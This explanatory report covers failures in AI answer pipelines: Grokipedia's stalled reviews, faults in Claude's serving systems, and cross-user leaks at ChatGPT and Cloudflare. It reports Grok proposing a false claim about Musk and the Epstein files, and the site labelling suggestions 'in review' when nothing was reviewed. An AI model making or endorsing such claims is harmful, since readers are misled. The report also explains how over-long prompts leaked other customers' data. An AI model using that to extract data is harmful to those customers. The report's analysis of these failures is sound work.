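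DiResta and Robertson found this by comparing the live logs with the Tow Center's older copy. In that copy, Grok had approved ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales in the site's first week. The live log showed nine of them as rejected, although the article appeared to include their content.

A damaged log can be worse for an auditor than a missing one. An auditor will notice that a log is missing and look for other evidence, but may not notice that a log is damaged, because its figures look like any others. Someone using the live log on Scales would calculate an acceptance rate of 10%, when the true rate for those edits was 100%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the errors the researchers describe all turn acceptances into rejections and so don't cancel out.

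Leaving out every edit with the error message doesn't fully correct the acceptance rate. If Grok accepted 70 of 100 suggestions and a rewrite relabelled 40 of those 70 as rejected, the log would show an acceptance rate of 30%. Removing the 40 relabelled edits would leave 30 acceptances among 60 edits, or 50%, still well below the true 70%.

The Tow Center's copy covers only October to January, so it can't correct the labels on edits made in the weeks between January and the rewrite. The wrong labels don't undermine the evidence for the freeze, because an edit wrongly marked as rejected would still appear as a decision, and the logs contained no approvals or rejections after April. But if the 76.5% approval rate comes from the relabelled logs, it is probably too low.

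### Old articles in new answers

Grokipedia's text also reaches people who never visit the site. In a count published in March 2026 and cited by DiResta and Robertson, Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

The Verge asked AI companies about these citations in January 2026. TechYes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia*, a copy of The Verge's report, quotes OpenAI's reply that citations allow users "to explore and assess the reliability of sources directly". But the name and link in a citation don't show that the source has stopped updating. The chatbot writes its answer on the day of the question, usually in the present tense, and an extract from an April article can look just like one from July.

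Following the link would not have helped much. In the site's early days, EDMO noted that articles had a caption, "fact-checked by Grok", with the number of weeks since the check. If the caption was still there in August, it should have shown about 15 weeks or more. That would not look unusual on a single page, since an article about a medieval king may need no changes for a year. To recognize the freeze, a reader would have had to open the edit logs of several busy articles and notice that all the decisions stopped in the same week. Few readers would do this by hand, but chatbot companies could automatically check whether their sources are still being updated.

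### Evidence of harm

DiResta and Robertson wrote that a frozen encyclopedia "could propagate" outdated information, but they gave no example of a chatbot answer that was wrong for this reason. The Ahrefs count, published in March before reviews stopped, shows only how often chatbots cited Grokipedia while the site was still active.

Citations may have fallen since then. The search-marketing agency Stan Ventures, using Ahrefs' estimates, reported that Grokipedia's monthly visits from search fell from about 1.16 million in February to under 210,000 by April. PPC Land reported a further loss of visibility in Google in August, which could also have reduced citations in ChatGPT, which appears to use scraped Google results. But people were still reading the site in June, when the analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits from all sources.

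Much of the frozen text was also as accurate in August as it had been in April. The articles on the Beatles and Alexander the Great, both among the most viewed, would have needed few updates. Articles about living people, companies and public offices do go out of date, and chatbots are especially likely to search the web when asked about these subjects. A search about a famous person would probably also find recent news that contradicts the old article. An outdated article is more dangerous when its subject is obscure, because Grokipedia may be one of the few sources about that person.

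Some entries did go out of date. The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noted in *Slopopedia lurches back* that Grokipedia did not record the deaths of several people who had died since April, including the actor Sam Neill, until updates resumed. The updates also changed Andy Burnham's listed office from mayor of Greater Manchester to prime minister.

Even if an answer that cited Grokipedia in July was wrong, the freeze might not have caused the error. PolitiFact reviewed the site in November 2025 and found that passages that differed from Wikipedia lacked citations, cited sources that did not support them, or were misleading or opinionated. The freeze kept out bad edits as well as good ones. On 31 January, a day after the release of new files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok had suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. CJR pointed out that the latest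 batch mentioned him several times.

The best-documented harm was to people who wanted something corrected. Anyone with a false claim in their Grokipedia biography could still fill in the form, but no person or program was acting on it. Grok had approved 8,658 suggestions without applying them. If it had kept approving suggestions at its earlier rate, it would also have approved about 10,000 of the 13,002 still in the queue.

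### The restart in September

Grokipedia began updating again in the last week of September 2026, about five months after its last decisions. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reports that version 0.3 has a redesigned home page that lists recent edits, and that the live page of edits is back in a new form. Benji Taylor, SpaceXAI's head of design, presented the new version as a refreshed Grokipedia.

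Neither IT之家 nor Camestros Felapton reports any explanation for the halt. In August the company had not responded to The Verge's questions, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. DiResta and Robertson did not know then whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had given up on the project, but the restart shows that it had not given up for good. xAI may have planned a rebuild, but the changes IT之家 describes are mostly visual and don't explain why all editing had to stop. Even if xAI paused the site on purpose, it was false to label suggestions "in review" when nobody was reviewing them.

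Camestros Felapton still found many errors on less prominent pages after the restart. Chatbots may also keep using old text from their stored copies. If ChatGPT's copies of Grokipedia last up to 90 days, like the Wikipedia copies that Resoneo dated, ChatGPT could use a page stored just before the restart, with information from April, until late December.

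## The same model, served with faults: Claude in August and September 2025

In the Reddit and Grokipedia cases, the sources behind an answer changed or went stale. Answers can also get worse while the sources and the model stay the same. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. Users began complaining in early August, and the company gave its full explanation on 17 September.

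### Between the model and the user

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. To answer questions with the model, a company has to load the weights onto processors, send each request to a server with room for it, and run software that turns the model's calculations into text. Engineers can change any of these steps without changing the weights.

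In September 2025, Anthropic told developers in its documentation that models with the same date in their names were identical on every platform and allowed "stable performance". In a later edition, Anthropic explains that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but the request router, the safety filters and the software that picks each word can change. If a stable model starts to behave differently, the company considers an update to these parts the most likely cause.

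In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon measured how much serving can affect a model's accuracy. They gave about 25,000 test questions to a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, and it got 42.43% right. When they kept the same weights but used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers to store the KV cache and do part of the calculation, the score fell to 41.65%, a drop too large to put down to chance. A compressed version of a larger Llama scored 18%, against 57% for the original. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same compressed model in different serving software, so they suspected a bug in the first program.

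According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude runs on three kinds of processors: Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own services, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of processor needs its own tuning, but Anthropic aims to give users the same quality on all of them.

The three faults overlapped in time and affected different Claude models, which range in size from Haiku, the smallest, through Sonnet to Opus, the largest.

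| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | None |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | None |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to 4 September | None |
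| | Opus 3, probably | Late August to 12 September | None |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers that would give Sonnet 4 a context window of one million tokens. From 5 August its router sent some shorter requests to these servers, and the answers were worse. The company did not explain why the new servers handled short requests badly.

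At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two because the change looked ordinary.

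Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a customer using Vertex AI could truthfully report no problems with Claude.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The rate per request could still have been low, because programmers send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

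The chances were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a request were likely to go to the same server. Companies often route this way because the server may still hold the conversation in its KV cache. As a hypothetical example of the effect on users, suppose that 1,000 people each send 100 requests, that 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong servers, and that answers fail 10% of the time normally and 30% of the time on the wrong servers.

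| | Routing at random | Completely sticky routing |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one misrouted request | About 550 | 8 |
| Misrouted requests per affected user | 1 or 2, usually | 100 |
| Failures per 100 requests for an affected user | Slightly more than 10 | 30 |
| Failure rate across all requests | 10.16% | 10.16% |

Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes. With completely sticky routing, eight people would see three times as many failures as before, and the other 992 would see no change. A company that watched only the overall failure rate could not tell the two extremes apart. If the eight complained online, most replies would come from people whose Claude was working as usual.

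### Stray characters

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

This was the easiest of the three faults to recognize, because a reader can spot a Thai word in an English paragraph without statistical analysis. A program can also search for such characters, and Anthropic has added a test for them to its release process.

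The stray-character fault was probably also the first that the company announced. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quoted a late-August notice about a rollout of new serving software. In it, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours, ending early on 28 August, and that users might have seen "malformed responses". The dates match those of the stray-character fault. If this was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4. Willison thought the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

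### The dropped token

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, in which the software keeps tokens from the most probable down until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest.

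In an invented example, a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and the threshold is 0.99.

| Next word | Model's probability | Chance of selection, normally | Chance if the top token is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 90.9% | 0% |
| Sydney | 6% | 6.1% | 66.7% |
| Melbourne | 3% | 3.0% | 33.3% |
| All others | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The third fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the list. In the example, the model gives the right answer, Canberra, a probability of 90%, but with that token removed, the user reads a fluent sentence that names Sydney or Melbourne. The fault does more damage when the lost token had a higher probability. If two synonyms each had a probability of about 45%, losing one would hardly matter.

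This fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround for this case and later traced the problem to arithmetic.

Claude's models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, but the part of the TPU that processes these probabilities works in 32 bits, which keeps about seven. The compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, can save time by running some steps in 32 bits, and its default settings allow this. Two steps that should agree on the most probable token could therefore be comparing slightly different numbers.

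Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4012. The nearest value the 16-bit format can store is 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it reads their probabilities in 16 bits, so it compares 0.4004 with 0.4012 and discards the top token. Anthropic's actual code was more complicated, but a mismatch of this kind could make it lose the top token.

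In late August 2025 the engineers released code that corrected the mismatch. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in an operation called approximate top-k.

A top-k operation finds a chosen number, *k*, of the most probable tokens. Doing this exactly was slow, because Claude is too large for one chip and the probabilities are spread over tens of them. Anthropic therefore used a faster, approximate version that could make mistakes near the bottom of the list, where errors hardly matter because the tokens are so improbable. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), this version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The fix had thus made some answers worse, much like the harmful corrections that Sculley and colleagues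 warned about.

The fault was very hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the problem as resolved on 9 September, but three days later the company added Opus 3 to the affected models. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

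During the investigation, Anthropic found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, so it switched from the approximate version.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic normally checks each change with benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), safety tests and spot checks by engineers. It also releases each change to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks did not catch the faults.

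Anthropic's evaluations were noisy, so ordinary variation in the scores could hide a real decline. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a line of code with a syntax error, it may see the error message, fix the line and finish the task. A benchmark that scores only the finished task would record a success, although a user would have waited longer.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so the engineers had too few bad answers to study. There is good reason to keep these limits, since serving software can itself leak one customer's data to another. Anthropic said it would build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy protections.

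The symptoms also varied with the platform, the model and the day. One user saw Thai characters, another got poor code and a third had no trouble, so together their reports looked like random complaints about a product with millions of users. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Users could not check this from their answers, because a deliberate reduction in quality and an accidental fault can look the same. The evidence for the compiler fault goes beyond the company's word, because Anthropic sent a short program that reproduced the error to Google's TPU compiler team, which had developed the approximate operation.

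### How many test answers a detector needs

The difficulty with noisy evaluations is sample size. In the invented example above, normal answers fail 10% of the time and misrouted ones 30%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30%, or 10.16%, so a tester needs enough samples to distinguish 10.16% from 10%.

The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each group, one from before the fault and one from after, is

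n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed (counting apparent changes in either direction), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| What the tester compares with normal service | Failure rate | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
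| All requests, with 0.8% misrouted | 10.16% | About 555,800 |
| All requests, with 16% misrouted | 13.2% | About 1,570 |
| Only requests on the wrong servers | 30% | About 60 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the required test size grows quickly as the difference shrinks. The difference in the first row is one-twentieth of that in the second, and its test has to be about 350 times as large.

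Anthropic promised after the incident to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. If the real failure rates were anything like the invented ones, such tests could have caught the jump in failures after 29 August with a couple of thousand answers. They would probably have missed the fault during its first three weeks if the company had looked only at the overall failure rate. Running the same test on each group of servers separately would need far fewer answers, as the last row shows, but the tester has to suspect that the servers differ. Customers can't do this, because they don't choose which server answers them.

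Testers can also manage with fewer questions if, as Kübler and colleagues recommend, they ask the same ones before and after a change and look only at the answers whose score flipped between right and wrong. If the change did no harm, the flips should go in both directions about equally often. Questions that always get the same score add no noise. If 2% of answers flip, a tester can detect the rise from 10% to 10.16% with about 61,000 questions, each asked twice, instead of 555,800 in each group.

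When the Amazon researchers repeated a test, or ran it on different hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped with no significant loss of accuracy. Their method flagged none of these harmless changes, but it did detect a real drop of 0.3 percentage points in the larger Llama's accuracy on about 20,000 questions.

The advantage is smaller for a chatbot that picks its words with some randomness. The researchers added enough randomness to make about 20% of the answers to one set of questions flip between runs, which again makes small declines hard to see. A company can turn off the randomness for its tests, but then the tests no longer match what its users receive and might miss a fault in the random selection of words.

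### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code again complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Neither the model's weights nor the service that developers' programs use through Anthropic's API had changed.

The earliest change was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before acting, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Anthropic explained the decision in a message in the product, and users could reverse it, but most kept the default. The company restored the higher setting on 7 April and called the change a mistake.

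On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code, which normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that Claude can refer back to the reasons for its edits. To reduce the cost of resuming an old session, the engineers wanted to clear this record once if the user had been away for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later step. A programmer who came back from a long lunch could find that Claude kept working but lost track of its earlier reasoning and repeated itself. Each clearing also made stored copies of the conversation useless, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

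On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final response. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Several of the weaknesses from 2025 recurred. Reports again looked like ordinary variation at first, Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems, and each change affected different users at different times. One change again hid another, because a new way of displaying Claude's reasoning suppressed the memory bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Many employees were also using a different version from customers, and Anthropic has promised to move more of them to the public one. The company did not name privacy limits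 as an obstacle this time.

The 2025 remedies mainly targeted the servers, but a product built on those servers can get worse even while the servers pass their tests. Anthropic discovered the 3% drop late because it had been running too narrow a set of tests, not because its samples were too small. If the figure means three percentage points, a couple of thousand answers would have been enough to detect the drop, by the formula above.

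Outsiders noticed the problem well before Anthropic explained it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints nine days beforehand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 of Claude's actions. She found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but InfoQ considered the symptoms a close match. Someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question has no such record to analyze. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer working with Claude can see a decline and correct it, but in an automated chain of tasks it may stay hidden until several steps later.

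In June 2026 Anthropic weakened some answers on purpose. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the new model gave less effective help with cutting-edge AI development and did not tell the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and by the next day the company had apologized and promised to make the limits visible. Two months earlier, in its account of the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic had written that it never intentionally degrades its models.

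The researchers learned of the limits from the document and would have struggled to find them by testing. With the invented failure rates of 10% and 30%, a tester who sampled Fable 5's traffic at random would need about 390 million answers in each group to detect a weakening that affected 0.03% of requests. A tester who already suspected the weakening and asked only about AI development would need about 60 in each group.

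## One user's data in another user's answer: ChatGPT in 2023 and Cloudflare in 2026

The faults in Claude's servers made some answers worse, but each answer still went to the person who asked for it. In cross-user leakage, users receive somebody else's material. OpenAI and Cloudflare have published technical accounts of such leaks, OpenAI about ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 and Cloudflare about a model it ran for developers in August and September 2026. In both cases, the software lost track of a request that should have ended.

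### How a cancelled request misdirected ChatGPT's data

ChatGPT's servers constantly look up small pieces of information about each user, such as the titles of past chats shown beside the conversation. To avoid querying the main database every time, they keep copies in Redis, a program that holds data in memory for quick access. OpenAI reported that week that the servers communicated with Redis through redis-py, an open-source library.

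The library keeps a pool of open connections, and each request uses one. A connection works like two queues. The server puts a request into the incoming queue, Redis processes it, and the reply appears in the outgoing queue. The server takes the next reply from that queue and returns the connection to the pool. The replies don't need labels as long as the server collects the reply to every request, because their order shows which request each one answers.

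That order broke down when the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. The connection went back to the pool with the reply still in it. In this invented example, three users' requests go through the same connection one after another.

| Request | Replies waiting in the queue | What the server takes from the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chat titles, cancelled after sending | Ana's titles | Nothing |
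| Ben's chat titles | Ana's titles, then Ben's titles | Ana's titles, which Ben sees |
| Chloe's billing details | Ben's titles, then Chloe's billing details | Ben's titles, which cause an error |

The software accepts Ana's reply as the answer to Ben's request because his request is also for a list of chat titles. Chloe's request is for billing details, so the software fails when it receives a list of titles, and Chloe has to try again. OpenAI reported that most mismatches ended in a server error, as Chloe's did. A mismatched reply passed as valid only if it happened to be the type of data requested.

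The proportion of mismatched answers that pass a check on the type of data depends on how varied the requests are. Suppose half of all requests ask for one type of data, 30% for a second and 20% for a third. Two random requests then have a 38% chance (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) of asking for the same type, so 38% of mismatches pass and the other 62% cause errors. With 20 equally common types, only 5% would pass. These invented figures show why a fault like this can produce many visible errors and fewer silent leaks. If Ana requests her list of titles, the check would reject a credit card record but accept Ben's list of titles.

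The bug in the library did little harm until cancellations became common. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server software and accidentally caused a surge in cancellations. Each connection then had a small chance of returning the wrong person's data.

### What ChatGPT users could see

Some users saw the titles of another person's chats. They may also have seen the first message of a new conversation, if both people were active at about the same time. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that Monday and then found that the same fault could have exposed billing details.

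This second exposure involved 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time. Another subscriber could have seen these subscribers' names, email addresses, billing addresses, card types, card expiration dates and the last four digits of their card numbers. OpenAI said the fault never exposed full card numbers.

The 1.2% is the share of subscribers active in those hours whose details were at risk. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a confirmation email sent to the wrong address, or by opening the page for managing a subscription at the wrong moment. OpenAI therefore believed that the number of people whose data someone else saw was extremely low. It acknowledged that a few cases could have occurred before 20 March, though it had confirmed none.

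OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a fix, notified the affected users and added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. This check should stop Ana's titles from reaching Ben if the queues get out of sync again, because it covers the data's owner as well as its type.

Ben would have had a good chance of recognizing the leak. ChatGPT's sidebar lists a user's own past conversations, so titles of conversations he never had would suggest that they came from another account. Ana would have had no such clue, because her screen could have looked the same as usual while Ben saw her titles.

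### What the KV cache holds and why requests share it

The Cloudflare leak put other people's material in a model's answers. Cloudflare's Workers AI service runs open models on the company's own processors, and developers' programs send them prompts and receive the replies. The leak occurred in the KV cache of one of these models, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A language model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. For each earlier token, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Roughly, the model uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is to the next one, and the value contains the information it takes from that token. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a model without a cache would have to process about 625,000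 tokens, because it would reprocess all the earlier tokens at each step. With the cache, it processes about 1,500.

Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, an engineering post from 3 August 2026, notes that with long prompts the KV cache usually fills a processor's memory before the model's weights do. Its measurements also show why companies make requests share this memory. In a test with Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, a single request received 137 tokens per second. When 32 requests ran together, each received about 49, but the total was 1,558, about 11 times as many from the same hardware.

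Hundreds of requests may therefore be reading and writing in the same physical memory. The serving software divides this memory into pages, assigns them to requests and takes them back afterward without wiping them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), a German report on the leak, explains that serving software commonly leaves old contents in place until the next request overwrites them, because this is faster. The practice is safe as long as no request reads a page before writing to it.

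Cloudflare also splits each request between two groups of servers so that it can tune and expand each group separately. Prefill servers read the prompt and compute a cache of its keys and values. Decode servers then receive a copy of the cache and write the answer. The copying adds another point where both groups' records of what each cache page contains have to match.

### How a rejected request leaked other customers' text

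Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on 26 October, attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that serves the model. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes the account at length, reports that Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3 to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory pool on the prefill servers had room for only 681,280 (65%).

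GLM-5.3 is hard to fit into memory at its full length. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another serving program, reports that they could not run the model with a million tokens on their hardware until they introduced a new method of moving part of the cache elsewhere. According to Cloudflare's August post, the company ran the previous model, GLM 5.2, on its decode servers with compressed weights that took about 52 GB on each processor, but kept the 88 GB version for prefill because it was faster there. If Cloudflare set up GLM-5.3 in the same way, its prefill servers had less memory left for the cache than its decode servers, and might have been short of space.

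The company knew about the mismatch before launch. According to KIberblick, it assumed that SGLang would reject a prompt that was too long and return an error. SGLang did mark such prompts as rejected, but the requests continued. With a prompt of 700,000 tokens, for example, the fault would have worked like this:

1. SGLang finds that the prompt does not fit, marks the request as rejected and substitutes a placeholder of one token.
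2. A later check looks at whether the request has finished, but not at whether SGLang has rejected it, and lets it continue.
3. The prefill server writes one page of the cache, for the placeholder.
4. The decode server reads all the pages it has reserved for 700,000 tokens. Apart from that one page, they still contain what earlier requests left there.
5. The model writes an answer from this material, and the customer's program receives it with the code for a successful request.

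If a page holds 64 tokens, the decode server in this example has reserved 10,938 pages, and the prefill server has filled one of them. The customer's own prompt has not reached the model. The leftover pages contain keys and values, which people can't read as text, but the model treats them as the text it should respond to. It can then quote, summarize or answer a stranger's prompt in fluent prose. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* that the fragments arrived without any error message.

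Cloudflare found 155 affected responses between 27 August and 9 September, or about 12 a day. All were to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, roughly half a million English words, and few customers send anything that long. But the leaked material came from "other customers' requests made to the same model shortly before", so a developer who sent GLM-5.3 a single page could have had that text leaked to someone else.

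The 155 figure counts answers that contained leaked data, and more than 155 customers may have had data leaked. If the earlier requests were about 20,000 tokens long and took up 313 pages each, the 10,938 pages in the example could hold data left over from about 35 requests. But the model may have used only a small part of that data, and several of the requests may have come from the same customer.

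Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault deliberately, and KIberblick adds that the requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts. Cloudflare says the fault affected none of its other models.

### What the tests before launch missed

Cloudflare's tests of GLM-5.3 checked the status codes and whether the output streamed, but not whether the answers were correct. A request with a 700,000-token prompt would have passed both checks, because the server returned a success code and text began to arrive.

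As a simple test of content, a tester could have put the sentence "The name of the boat is Marigold" at the start of a 900,000-token document and asked for the boat's name at the end. With this fault, the model would never have received the document and could only have guessed the name. Unlike the faults in Claude's servers, this one seems to have depended on length alone, so one such prompt would probably have been enough to reveal it.

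The same tester might still have underestimated the problem. On a test server that nobody else is using, the leftover pages come from the tester's own earlier prompts. The answer would be wrong but contain no one else's data, so the fault would look like a quality problem rather than a privacy problem.

Something similar may have happened in July. KIberblick reports that another SGLang user had described this bug publicly on 6 July, more than seven weeks before Cloudflare launched the model. The title of that report said that aborted prefill requests caused the decode server to "generate garbage", but did not mention a data leak. If that user was running SGLang for a single organization, any leftover text would have been the organization's own. The same bug is likely to get a lower priority when it is described as producing nonsense after an aborted request than when it is described as showing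 customers each other's prompts.

Cloudflare had warned about this danger in its August post, saying that at its volume of requests, even a one-in-a-billion mistake in managing the shared cache would happen regularly. It described a safeguard in which each page has a tag that changes whenever the software gives the page to a new request. Before the decode server reads a page, it compares the tag with the one the request expects and aborts the request if they differ. Cloudflare measured a slowdown of less than 1% from this check. The company could switch it on separately for each model, but the post does not list the models that used it.

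The check might not have stopped this leak even if it had been on. As the post describes it, the tag shows whether a page belongs to the request reading it. The leftover pages did belong to the over-long request, because the decode server had reserved them for it, but nothing new had been written to them. To catch that, the software would have to check the contents of the pages, or at least record which ones the prefill server had filled.

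### "Increased errors"

Cloudflare learned of the leak from Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, who reported it late on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty program. According to Digital Matters' timeline of the next day, Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 UTC with a corrected configuration and a patched version of SGLang.

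The company's status page listed a different problem that day. IsDown, a service that collects status pages, copied the notice as *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026).

| | Status notice, 9 September | Full account, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Increased errors" when using GLM 5.3 | Answers containing data from other customers' requests |
| Extent | Minor | 155 responses |
| Duration | About 5.8 hours | 27 August to 9 September |
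| Cause | Not stated | A memory pool that was too small, and a bug in SGLang |

The notice was probably accurate about the errors. The model was unavailable for 5 hours and 40 minutes, close to the length of the incident in the notice, and programs that tried to use it in that time would have failed. If so, the errors on the status page were a side effect of the repair. During the 13 days of the leak, GLM-5.3 returned success codes, so an ordinary count of errors would not have revealed the leak.

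Cloudflare had a good reason not to publish the details at once. Other companies were running the same software, and SGLang's developers did not release their fixes until October. If Cloudflare had published a precise description in September, attackers could have learned from it that a very long prompt could extract other people's data from those systems. Cloudflare and the SGLang team published their accounts on the same day, after the fixes were available, as is common with such flaws.

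Cloudflare could still have privately told the developers who used GLM-5.3 in those two weeks that some of their prompts might have reached other customers, without naming SGLang or the prompt length that triggered the fault. Digital Matters and KIberblick both point out that Cloudflare did not say in its account whether it had informed the affected customers. OpenAI published its report in the same week as its leak, and by then it had contacted the affected subscribers.

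Cloudflare may have found it harder to work out whom to tell. It could identify the 155 responses, and so the customers who received them, from the length of the prompts. To identify the customers whose text had leaked into those responses, it would have needed a record of which request had last used each page of memory, or had to read the leaked answers. Without such a record, it could still have notified everyone who used the model during the period. Breach notification laws may also have applied, depending on what the leaked prompts contained.

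### Fixes, and related faults in SGLang

Cloudflare enlarged the prefill pool to about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the longest prompt that GLM-5.3 accepts. It now compares the pool size with the prompt limit before it launches a model, and its patched version of SGLang rejects an over-long prompt before any data moves between servers. KIberblick advises other operators to repeat the comparison whenever they change the model's weights, how the weights are compressed or how the model is divided among processors, because each of these affects how much memory is left for the cache.

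While investigating, the SGLang team found a wider group of faults, which it described in its own security update of 26 October. According to KIberblick, if a request ends early while the prefill server is still sending its data, the decode server may already have given the request's pages to another user. The late data then lands in that user's cache. The team calls this a "distributed use-after-free", after a well-known programming error in which software keeps using memory it has already given up.

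This closely resembles the redis-py fault. In both, a request ends while its data is still on the way, and the data reaches whoever uses the connection or the memory next. The redis-py fault left a complete reply in a queue, whereas here part of one prompt could overwrite part of another. The answer might then mix two customers' material or be nonsense. KIberblick reports no actual leak through this route.

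The affected versions go back to early 2025. The faults were present in standard configurations, but only in installations that run prefill and decode on separate servers. Version 0.5.21 protected installations that used either of two common transfer programs, while those using the third needed version 0.5.22 from 19 October. Some further corrections came only in 0.5.23. Older branches of the software did not get the fixes.

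SGLang also gained an optional test in which the decode server compares the checksum of the cache it received with that of the cache the prefill server sent. A checksum is a short number calculated from the data, so unlike Cloudflare's page tags, it depends on the contents. The test is off by default because it takes extra work, and it does not yet support every type of model.

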